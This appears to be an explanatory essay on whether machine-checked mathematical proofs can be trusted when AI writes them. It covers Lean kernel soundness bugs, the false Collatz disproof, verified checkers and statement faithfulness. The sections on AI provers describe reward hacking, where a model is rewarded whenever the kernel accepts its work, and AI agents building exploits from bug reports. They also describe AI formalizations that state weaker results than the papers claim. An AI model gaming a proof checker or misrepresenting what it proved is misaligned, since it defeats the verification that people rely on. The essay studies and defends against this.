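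AI may reduce the work that certificates require for SMT. Philipp's agents extended z3 to write certificates, and verified checkers accepted them for all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages. Philipp cautions that these packages were the project's own, so the result shows only that the format covers the code it was built for. The agents also added another format to those that already exist. If AI makes it easy to write a format and a verified checker for every solver, there may be less pressure to agree on a common format.

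### Convincing a verifier that reads almost nothing

All the certificates described so far have to be read in full. In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved that this is avoidable in principle. Their result, the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), shows that any proof an ordinary checker can check in a reasonable time has a longer version that a verifier can test by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. Any supposed proof of a false statement fails each test at least half the time, so its chance of passing twenty independent tests is less than one in a million.

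This seems impossible at first, because a single wrong step in an ordinary proof would escape almost any spot check. The rewriting spreads the error. Take two lists of a million numbers that differ in one place. Instead of comparing entries, draw a polynomial through each list, a curve of degree below one million. Two different polynomials of that degree can agree at fewer than a million points. If the verifier compares them at a random point out of 2⁶¹, about two billion billion, the chance of missing the difference is below one in a trillion. (The arithmetic takes place in a finite number system, so there really are only that many points.)

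A proof works similarly. The prover writes each step as a row of numbers and fits a polynomial to each column. The requirement that each row follows from earlier ones becomes an equation between polynomials. One bad step makes the equation fail at almost every point, so checking a few random points is enough to expose it. Further random tests confirm that the prover's numbers come from polynomials of low degree.

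The method assumes that the prover fixed the proof before learning which points the verifier would choose. In practice, the prover sends only a short cryptographic fingerprint of the proof, called a hash, and then reveals the entries the verifier asks for. This is safe if the prover cannot find two different texts with the same hash. Most systems avoid this exchange of messages by computing the "random" points from the hash, which adds the assumption that the hash's output is as good as random. Some systems also need secret numbers at the start, which somebody has to destroy afterwards. The result is a succinct proof, often only kilobytes long, but it is convincing only if the prover lacks the computing power to break the cryptography.

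The prover still needs a complete ordinary proof, and converting it takes a lot of computing resources. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) deals with SAT certificates that a company might want to keep secret. Its method is zero-knowledge, meaning that the verifier learns essentially nothing except that the formula is unsatisfiable. The method turns each clause into a polynomial whose roots stand for the clause's literals. An earlier system, ZKUNSAT, handled 220 of 510 proofs from the 2002 SAT Competition within 32 gigabytes of memory, and the new method handled about 62% more. Neither is succinct, since the verifier takes part in every step. Another system, ZK-ProVer, greatly reduces the verifier's work, but its prover can need ten times as much memory as ZKUNSAT's.

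Work on succinct proofs for proof assistants is at an early stage. In 2024 the cryptographers Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh presented zkPi, which produces a succinct proof that a Lean theorem has a proof. It handled more than half of the theorems in Lean's standard library, but only about one in seven of Mathlib's, within a few minutes per theorem. General tools can produce succinct proofs that a program, such as a proof checker, ran correctly. *Proof verification by polynomial Fingerprinting* (2025) calls these tools very slow, because they encode every operation of the hardware, and sketches a way to test the formal proof directly. For the Riemann hypothesis, a succinct proof would spare each new verifier from checking the full export, but somebody would first have to convert that export, and the conversion is far beyond the scale of these experiments.

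### A theorem without a reusable argument

The 200-terabyte certificate for the two-colour Pythagorean problem would hardly help an AI system solve the problem for three colours. Its clauses concern the variables of one formula, and because that formula is unsatisfiable, it implies every possible clause. A clause in the certificate therefore need not express any fact about colourings. Some clauses follow from only part of the formula and would be true statements about that part, but to identify these clauses, a prover would have to trace their hints through the certificate.

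The theorem itself is easier to reuse. But a checker's verdict is only a program's output, and Szeider points out that other formal developments cannot cite it as a lemma. Szeider's tool, lrat-catcher, turns the verdict into a named Lean theorem. It relies on a general proof that Lean's LRAT checker is correct, runs that checker as compiled code, and records the outcome as an axiom, so the theorem's axiom listing goes beyond Lean's usual three. Szeider used it to solve the empty-hexagon problem again, passing 174 terabytes of certificates through Lean without storing any of them. Later proofs can build on the theorem, but they cannot reuse the reasoning in the certificates.

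A succinct proof gives another prover even less to work with. It can be ideal for checking, since a few kilobytes can replace terabytes, and a zero-knowledge version deliberately hides the argument. A system that receives one can cite the theorem, but it has to start over to prove a slightly stronger statement.

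## Whether the checker can be trusted when an AI writes the proof

A proof that nobody has read is only as believable as the program that accepted it. The usual argument for trusting such programs goes back to the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who in the late 1960s started Automath, one of the first systems for checking mathematics by computer. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if its proofs can be checked by a separate program that is small enough for people to trust.

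The criterion supports an argument with three premises:

1. The rules of the logic never lead to a false theorem.
2. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows those rules.
3. The checker ran correctly on this proof, and nothing altered its verdict.

If all three hold, the theorem is true, no matter who wrote the proof. Whether the formal statement means what its readers think is a separate problem. The trusted base is everything whose failure could produce a false verdict, including the checker, the compiler that turned it into machine code, the software libraries it calls and the hardware.

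Lean's kernel used to have an excellent record of following its rules. In *Lean4Lean*, a paper on verifying a checker for Lean, Mario Carneiro writes that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. But almost everyone who used Lean 3 was trying to write correct proofs, and an accidental mistake gets past a faulty kernel only if it happens to trigger the fault, which is unlikely.

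An AI prover that keeps trying until the kernel accepts something is more likely than a person to trigger a kernel bug, because it can make far more attempts. Suppose one attempt in a million triggered a bug. A person who made a hundred attempts at a false theorem would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of "proving" it, while a system that made ten million attempts would almost certainly do so. The risk would be lower for a true theorem, because the system might well find a real proof first. Training can make the problem worse if the model is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts its work, because an exploit then gets the same reward as a proof.

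Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes but want a valid proof, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

The risk of hitting a soundness bug in the kernel grows more slowly than the length of an AI-written proof, because most of a very long proof repeats the same few kinds of step, and soundness bugs tend to involve unusual ones. But length also weakens human review, since a reader who might notice a bizarre definition in a ten-page file would almost certainly miss it among many thousands of files.

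### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a formal disproof, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. The disproof was wrong, and *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains how it passed both checkers.

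The fault in Lean's kernel concerned nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a list is either empty or an item followed by a list. A nested inductive type uses another inductive type in its definition, such as a tree that consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. To handle the tree, the kernel generates an auxiliary type that stands for "list of trees" and processes the two types together.

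Types can have parameters, such as "numbers" in "list of numbers". A parameter is phantom if it doesn't appear in anything stored in the type's members. The kernel dropped phantom parameters when it generated the auxiliary type, so it never checked what the author had put there. An author could put in an expression that broke the typing rules and use it to prove `False`, from which every other statement follows, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

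An ordinary script could not do this, because the elaborator checks those arguments and would have rejected the bad one. The exploit needed metaprogramming code, which runs inside Lean and can pass declarations directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did check that place, but it had an unrelated bug. Some expressions extract one component of a structure, such as the first half of a pair, and name the structure's type. Older versions of nanoda did not verify that name. The disproof put an expression that these versions wrongly accepted in the place that Lean's kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and it was fixed a week before Lean's bug came to light, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

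On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The Lean team proposed a fix an hour later and released a patched version the same day. In the release note, the team warned that even Comparator, the tool Lean recommends for suspicious proofs, was vulnerable to the bug.

The episode weakens the case for relying on several checkers. If two checkers each independently missed one bad proof in a thousand, both would miss only one in a million. That calculation fails when the proof's author can study both programs and build one proof that exploits faults in each, or when the checkers derive from the same code. Carneiro's checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code. De Moura still concludes that checking with an independent kernel works, since the disproof needed two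 different bugs, one of them already fixed.

### What AI-assisted testing found

The Collatz bug was one of several soundness bugs found around the same time. Six days before Gopinathan's report, Lean had released a patch for another, which Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release note, only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit that bug, and such a program already had more direct ways to cheat.

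Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean team search the kernel for bugs with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0, dated 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel. Five of them fixed definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the Collatz bug. Two of these five bugs still affected exported proofs, which put people who checked proofs with Comparator alone at risk. De Moura reported that nanoda caught all the mistakes from this round of Selsam's search.

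Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0 describe three more ways to prove `False`, which OpenAI's internal models later found.

One flaw came from how the kernel stored equalities it had already found. The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are equal. Its test never accepts unequal expressions, but it misses some equal ones. To save time, the kernel merged expressions that had passed the test into groups and treated all members of a group as equal. The result of a comparison could therefore depend on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier. A crafted input exploited this to create a definition whose type did not match its computation rule.

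Another bug let data be extracted from proofs. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, which is safe only if nobody can extract data from them. Suppose one proof that "some number exists" uses 0 and another uses 1. The two proofs count as equal, so if a program could extract the number from each, 0 would equal 1. The kernel forbids this, but when it could not determine whether something was a proposition, it treated it as not being one instead of rejecting the term, which allowed the extraction. Nanoda accepted the same invalid proof.

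The last bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean runs. The runtime counts the references to each object to free its memory once nothing uses it. Forcing a 32-bit counter past its limit made it start again from its lowest value. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this to produce a false proof.

| Bug | Lean's kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
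|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (Collatz) | accepted | rejected, if up to date | accepted |
| Order-dependent equality | accepted | rejected | not reported |
| Data extracted from a proof | accepted | accepted | believed to reject |
| Overflowing counter | accepted | unaffected | not reported |

No checker in the table has a clean record, but in each row at least one current checker rejected the false proof or is thought to do so, which is a fair argument for running several. The three later bugs needed deliberately constructed inputs, and ordinary source code would not have triggered them. My made-up figure of one attempt in a million is therefore far too pessimistic for a prover that only writes normal scripts.

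### Whether AI provers exploit bugs unasked

AI systems can exploit such bugs. An OpenAI agent that was given the report of the equality bug produced two distinct exploits. De Moura said of the Collatz disproof that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels", a comment reproduced by the security site Openwall (2026).

Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, wrote on 3 December 2026 that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. The apparent exceptions were publicity stunts in which a person had made the agent look sneaky.

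The published cases mostly fit this. Selsam was deliberately looking for bugs. The Collatz disproof comes closest to a counterexample, but de Moura's account does not include the instructions Kumar gave the AI. Kumar thinks it is a coincidence that the disproof appeared so soon after nanoda's bug was reported, but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. Breitner's explanation is that models strong enough to find the kernel bug had just become available.

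The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring. People examined the Collatz disproof closely because its conclusion was sensational, but an exploit behind a theorem that everyone expected to be true would attract much less attention. After each repair, anyone can look for such exploits by running old proofs through the new kernel, since a proof that relied on the bug will fail.

### Rechecking in isolation

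After the Collatz episode, some people suggested removing or restricting metaprogramming to prevent this kind of attack. De Moura calls the idea misguided, because an attacker can also bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled files directly or modifying its memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad declarations by itself, in a separate process.

Lean 4.35.0 made this easier by adding the command `lake check` (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). It exports a project and rechecks the export with a program that contains little besides the official kernel. Both steps run in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can do to the rest of the computer. With the option `--paranoid`, the command also runs nanoda, lean4lean, two newer checkers called con-leche and con-ron, and a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory. The normal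 version might continue and give a wrong answer.

The tests in the Lean Kernel Arena now include the Collatz exploit, and by early December the arena had 36 checkers. According to a Lean presentation (2026), having many checkers is useful because when two independent kernels disagree, at least one has a bug that might otherwise go unnoticed. Lean's developers are also simplifying the logic itself in the Kernel Logic Renovation project. Simpler rules make a checker easier to write and leave fewer places for mistakes.

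Size is the main obstacle to external checking. In Sutherland's checks, the Riemann hypothesis export already needed more memory than most computers have. De Moura mentions a project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the current way of running external checkers will not scale that far, and he wants a compact binary format for exports and checkers that examine only what has changed since the last run.

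### What con-leche's proof establishes

More checkers and more tests make bugs rarer but don't rule them out. A proof that the checker is correct could rule out a whole class of bugs. Carneiro's lean4lean project has been working toward such a proof for years, but in August 2026 the proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura notes that finishing that part would have exposed the bug.

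Looking for a faster way, Breitner asked Claude at the end of July to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It handled a good part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he gave it up. Its successor, Con-leche, replaces the step-by-step justification with a single proof about the checker. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

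The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is all the definitions, axioms and theorems the checker has accepted. A model assigns a set to every type and an object to every expression, so that each expression's object belongs to the set for its type. A proof of a proposition therefore corresponds to a member of that proposition's set. The set for `False` is empty, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`.

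The theorem covers two premises of the original argument, because it concerns both Lean's logic and the program that applies it. It does not guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof, since a checker that rejected everything would also satisfy the theorem.

The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is free of contradictions. Carneiro's earlier work, which con-leche follows, used ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that the sets below any one of them satisfy all the ZFC axioms by themselves. Lean needs them because its types come in an endless series of levels, each containing the ones before. Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner for similar reassurance. The paper translates ZFC into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into ZFC with inaccessible cardinals.

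No proof in Lean could remove the assumption. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An outright Lean proof that this set theory is consistent, combined with the model, would give a Lean proof that Lean is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem Lean would then be inconsistent. A stronger system could prove the assumption, but its own consistency would be equally open to doubt. Most mathematicians are comfortable with ZFC, and many with inaccessible cardinals, because decades of work have turned up no contradiction.

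There is also some circularity, since the official kernel checked con-leche's proof, and a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Other checkers can examine the same proof, which reduces the worry.

The con-leche checker is fast despite being verified. On the full Mathlib export, it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Lean4lean was 20–50% slower than the official kernel in Carneiro's tests.

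### What remains in the trusted base

The theorem about con-leche concerns its source code, but a computer runs the machine code that Lean's compiler makes from it, with the help of Lean's runtime and GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers. The overflowing counter was a fault in that runtime. Another post, *who watches the watchers*, reported in April 2026 that a 156-byte ZIP file could make the runtime read data into a buffer far too small for it. Lean also no longer builds with older versions of GMP, because their bugs can, in rare cases, lead to unsound results.

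Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, addresses this risk. Breitner used AI to write the translation, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that it follows con-leche's algorithm. The two checkers depend on different compilers and runtimes, so the same fault is unlikely to occur in both. Both still depend on the processor and memory. Repeating the check on different hardware removes most of that risk, and is easy when the export is public.

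Authors can also enlarge the trusted base. The tactic `native_decide` proves a statement by running compiled code and accepting the result without checking it. Marc Ilunga's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses it in a joke proof of the theorem. For a one-character slice at an astronomically large position in a text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. The proof derives Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction. The kernel worked as intended, and `#print axioms` listed the extra axiom that `native_decide` had added. Szeider's tool for SAT certificates carries the same kind of risk.

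### Paulson's case against stored proofs

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz episode. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argues that proof assistants do not need to store proofs.

The alternative is the LCF design, which takes its name from a system that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. Milner created the programming language ML for it. In this design "theorem" is a protected data type, and only a few functions in the kernel, one for each basic rule of the logic, can create a value of that type. Other code can call these functions in any combination but has no other way to make a theorem. In HOL Light, which follows this design, one can prove the earlier example like this:

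```
let th = ASSUME `p /\ q` in
DISCH `p /\ q` (CONJ (CONJUNCT2 th) (CONJUNCT1 th))
```

`ASSUME` produces the theorem that p and q hold on the assumption that they do. `CONJUNCT2` and `CONJUNCT1` extract its halves, `CONJ` joins them in the opposite order, and `DISCH` turns the assumption into the "if" part of the result. Each function returns a theorem, and the kernel enforces the rules as the program runs. Afterwards the computer holds the statement "if p and q, then q and p", marked as a theorem, and doesn't have to keep any record of the steps, whereas Lean would keep a proof term. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* presents these two approaches as the classic ways to isolate the trusted part of a prover.

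Paulson compares storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. Stored proofs take up a lot of memory, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, an independent checker also failed to catch the error.

He also objects to rich kernels. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, and Rocq's has rules for recursive functions, which have caused several soundness bugs. In HOL Light and Isabelle, developers construct these types and functions from a few basic axioms. The work is tedious, but a mistake in it cannot cause a contradiction, because it happens outside the kernel. Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle (a verified version of HOL Light) to anyone who cares most about soundness. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

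The case against rich kernels is strong. The Collatz bug was in the kind of code that Paulson would keep out of the kernel, and Breitner's tool, which rebuilds inductive types from five basic ones, does much of the work that Paulson recommends. But a system can store proofs and still have a small kernel. Metamath records every step, and people have written checkers for it in a few hundred lines of code.

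On 30 July, Paulson claimed that independent checkers never catch anything. Within weeks, nanoda had rejected false proofs that the official kernel accepted, although these proofs came from people testing the kernel and nobody had believed them.

De Moura's post-mortem, published two days later, contains an answer to Paulson's post, which it does not mention. He counts the separation of the kernel from everything else among the main advantages of proof terms. An LCF kernel usually runs in the same process as the tactics that call it and relies on the programming language to stop them from forging theorems. HOL Light is written in OCaml, a dialect of ML with a function that can give a value any type without a check. An honest author would never use that function to forge a theorem, but a user who runs an unknown AI's proof script has to make sure the script does not.

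### Sending a proof out of an LCF system

The difference matters in practice when one system sends a proof to another. A theorem in an LCF system is a value in one computer's memory. If the sender transmits only the statement, the receiver has no reason to believe it. If the sender transmits the script, the receiver has to run it, as in Lean.

The remaining option is to record each call to the kernel's functions and send the record for another program to replay. That record is a proof object, even if the sender's system never stores it. OpenTheory, an exchange format for the HOL family of proof assistants, works roughly this way. In an exchange with Paulson on an Isabelle mailing list, the Isabelle developer Makarius Wenzel wished for an independently written HOL checker and a proper export from Isabelle to OpenTheory. He said the export would require some reforms in Isabelle.

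Storage is the easiest part of Paulson's complaint to answer. Andrej Bauer argued on the blog Mathematics and Computation (2016) that the important things are to communicate proofs efficiently and to verify them, neither of which requires storing them in explicit form. Even Rocq's proof terms omit many calculation steps, which its kernel recomputes when it checks them. An LCF system could stream its steps to a remote checker, as some SAT solvers do, so neither side would need to store the whole proof.

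## Whether the formal statement says what it is meant to say

Even a perfect checker establishes only that a formal statement follows from the axioms. For this to show that a paper's theorem is true, the formal statement must be faithful, which means that it has the same meaning as the informal statement. Every definition that the formal statement depends on must be faithful too.

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the informal statement, which it never receives. Comparing the formal statement with a second formal version does not settle the question, because someone must then judge whether the second version is faithful. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, call this the grounding regress and trace the idea to James Fetzer's 1988 article on program verification. They conclude that the regress always ends in a human judgement,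 but their argument supports only the slightly weaker conclusion that it ends in a judgement no formal check can replace. An AI system that reads both English and Lean can also make this judgement, and like a person it can get it wrong.

### Fermat's Last Theorem with zeros

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In the Xena post that supplied the tests for the Riemann hypothesis, Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance. It amounts to this:

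```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The symbol `ℕ` stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the definition anyway, since a false statement is still a statement. The repair is to add the hypotheses `0 < a` and `0 < b`. (There is no need for `0 < c`, because two positive numbers cannot add up to 0.)

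This mistake would do little damage. Nobody can prove a false statement, so a prover would keep failing until someone looked for the reason. A mistake that leaves the statement true but makes it easier to prove is worse. Suppose the author had required n to be at least 3 and also, by mistake, less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem would hold trivially, and an AI prover would prove it within seconds.

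Faulty definitions can also make a formal statement say something unintended. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates this with small Lean files. One proves that 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system whose only member is 0, where every numeral stands for 0. Another redefines the plus sign so that it adds one too many. A third defines "prime" without requiring the number to be at least 2, and proves that 1 is prime. Lean's kernel and nanoda accept all three, and the axiom listings contain nothing suspicious, so people can notice the problem only by reading the statements and definitions.

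In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean even if an AI writes all of it.

### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard's post sets out four questions to ask about a Lean project, particularly one that an AI wrote:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
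4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Code can compile without proving its theorem, which is why the third question is separate. It may contain a `sorry`, or an extra axiom from which the theorem follows immediately. One of Sonny's files uses a debugging option to switch off the kernel check and then "proves" `False`. The file compiles cleanly and its axiom listing is empty, but a program that replays the stored proof rejects it.

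Computers can do most of the work on the last three questions. In November 2026, the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland asked all four about its own 26 Lean files. Its report, *The Footprint Moved*, says that six kernels accepted every file. But when AI agents compared the files with the site's pages, they found thirteen sentences that claimed more than the files prove. They listed another twenty possible discrepancies for later. In most of those, the file proves something exact about its own definition, while the page describes the real thing that the definition stands for.

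### How Comparator matches statements

Readers can answer the third question with Comparator, the tool that Lean's reference manual recommends for unreviewed AI proofs. It uses a challenge file and a solution file. The challenge file contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and someone the reader trusts should write or inspect it. The solution file contains the same theorem with a real proof and may come from anyone. Comparator's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, shows a short configuration file that names the two files, the theorems to compare and the permitted axioms.

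Comparator translates the challenge and solution files into the kernel's language, then compares their statements and the definitions those statements use. A solution that redefined the plus sign would fail, because its `2 + 2` would expand to a different expression from the one in the challenge. Comparator also checks the axioms and runs the proof through the kernel.

Comparator's result depends on the challenge file, whose imports must be trustworthy. The user also must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because compiling it can run hostile code. If the challenge file contained Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, Comparator would check whether the solution proved that faulty version.

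An author can also write the challenge by copying the statement out of a finished project. One contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of the Lean community's discussions, recommends this because it gives readers a short file to inspect. For the Riemann hypothesis, about twenty lines were enough.

### How much people still have to read

Other statements need far more code. The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, concerns spaces defined by polynomial equations. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean version of the statement that takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, without any proof. The file first has to define some necessary notions that Mathlib still lacks.

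The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. It consists of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. The file with the final statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote. About 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that a reader has to check, including those of the sporadic groups. In mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

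He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. Suppose the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group by mistake. The real Monster would then be missing from the list, so the theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would be false and have no proof. The proof is therefore good evidence against omissions, but it doesn't rule out superfluous entries, because the theorem would still be true with them. If one definition were so loose that every simple group satisfied it, the theorem would become trivial.

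In another case, Kallel and El Louadi measured how much text a person must read to check the formal statements. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean proofs, in a repository called ten-proofs. The statements are in twelve challenge files, separate from the proofs. The proofs take up 21.6 million bytes and the statements about 57,000, a ratio of 379 to 1. The longest statement file is under 11,000 bytes.

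The ratio makes the task look easier than it is, because it compares byte counts and doesn't measure how hard the definitions are to check. Those twelve files contain 218 definitions of their own, although each imports all of Mathlib. The file for a result on the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, defines its own Turing machines and its own version of the complexity class NP. A reader has to compare every such definition with the standard one, and few people know both the field and Lean well enough to do so. The ratio also improves when proofs get longer. If OpenAI's proofs had been twice as long, it would have been 758 to 1, but readers would have had the same statements and definitions to check.

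The repository's records list its review status as "agent-reviewed", so there is no record that a human expert checked the statements. Kallel and El Louadi argue that such experts are now the bottleneck. OpenAI reported a computing cost of under $2,000 per problem, but making proofs cheaper does not increase the number of specialists who can judge what the statements mean.

Their main example is a dispute over one of the ten results, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture. The conjecture is roughly that, for certain infinite groups, an algebra constructed from the group determines the group. In these groups, every element g except the identity must have infinitely many conjugates hgh⁻¹, where h ranges over the group. A critique that appeared within a day alleged that OpenAI's groups fail this condition. Four weeks later the dispute continued, and some participants had asked language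 models to settle it.

Kallel and El Louadi take no side and classify this as the kind of mismatch that takes the most work to check. But they also say that the formal statement includes the condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, this objection is already settled, because the kernel would have rejected a proof about groups that failed the condition. The 21 other local definitions in that file are more worth checking. For example, the definition of property (T) covers only Hilbert spaces from a single level of Lean's hierarchy of types, and an expert has to decide whether that restriction matters.

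### Papers whose code omits the main theorem

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, and about 45% of them came with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code and finds that for about 38 of these, roughly one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Buzzard suspects that the company published before some of the formalizations were finished.

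OpenAI presented Paper 194, for example, as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that dates from 1960. But the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive but smaller result. OpenAI keeps that statement in a folder of Comparator challenges, so anyone can confirm that the proof matches the challenge, but this doesn't check whether the conjecture has been proved. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) named another likely case, the paper on the homotopy hypothesis.

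Smaller differences are also common. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) says that many of the release's prose and Lean versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways". In November Buzzard still had no reason to expect any of the code to fail his tests, but many of the papers had not been tested.

### The Navier–Stokes theorem and its manuscript

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It showed that they do not, because a smooth flow can break down in finite time under a suitable smooth external force. De Domenico (2026), in *No, AI hasn’t officially solved Navier–Stokes. Yet*, notes that OpenAI presented this as cases C and D of the official problem, which cover infinite and periodic space. OpenAI released a 166-page manuscript and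 a Lean proof. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, the Lean work took 17 hours after 88 hours of research by about 10,000 agents.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows at least two places where the Lean proof is not a translation of the manuscript.

One of them is Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation. To control m derivatives of the solution, the manuscript uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5 and is therefore weaker. The Lean theorem was still enough for the final result, probably because the functions involved have derivatives of every order. The manuscript's stronger version also looks correct, although the Lean code does not check its short proof. That proof relies on the fact that the sum of 1/(1 + |k|)³ over all points k of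 a two-dimensional grid is finite.

The other example is a bound on a term involving pressure. The Lean proof uses a different argument and proves a different bound, and neither bound directly implies the other.

In a much simpler experiment, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this gives −1, while the expression equals 1. The model found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a correct proof. A system that has to produce something Lean accepts will repair a faulty argument or replace it, and the Lean file won't show that the original was wrong.

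Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the formal theorem to be correct, but they explicitly make no claim about whether the manuscript's argument is correct. Avigad and colleagues also see little doubt that the solution is right, but they call the release's prose proof "mostly incomprehensible".

The Lean proof is some evidence for the prose argument, because it rules out a false conclusion, which would have meant that the argument contained an error. The abstract of *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* is therefore a little too strong when it suggests that formalization may offer no confidence in the prose argument. Agreement between the two proofs on many intermediate lemmas would be further evidence. But a reader who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 with four derivatives still has to check the manuscript's proof or ask for a new Lean proof of that exact lemma.

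### Why no program can always translate faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is impossible in general. Their example starts with a numbered list of all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in a fixed number of variables, at least ten. For the e-th polynomial, pₑ, a textbook defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(nₑ + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

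The algebra is trivial, but it only makes sense if nₑ exists. For some polynomials the equation has a solution for every n, so there is no smallest exception. For example, with fewer variables, x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. In such cases a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark, because it is about a number that does not exist.

Lean's usual function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore sets nₑ to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the proof without warning.

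The theorem is that no program can decide, for every e, whether nₑ exists, even if it can consult an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program will eventually stop. The proof uses the work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem, which showed that polynomial equations can encode the behaviour of any program. Deciding whether nₑ exists is then as hard as deciding whether some input makes a given program run forever. Bastounis and colleagues construct increasingly hard versions, with no upper limit, by alternating "for all" and "there exists" more times in the definition of nₑ. On this basis they call faithful translation harder than any computational problem.

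The mathematics is sound, but the result concerns an ideal translator that must handle every polynomial on the list, never make a mistake and never answer "I don't know". Human mathematicians couldn't meet this standard either. A practical system can ask the author why nₑ exists, and a competent author will usually have a proof. The system can also translate the remark as "if nₑ exists, then …", which is true in every case and makes the hidden assumption explicit. The theorem does not show that any particular paper is hard to translate. The practical warning that Lean may accept an unfaithful translation does not depend on computability theory.

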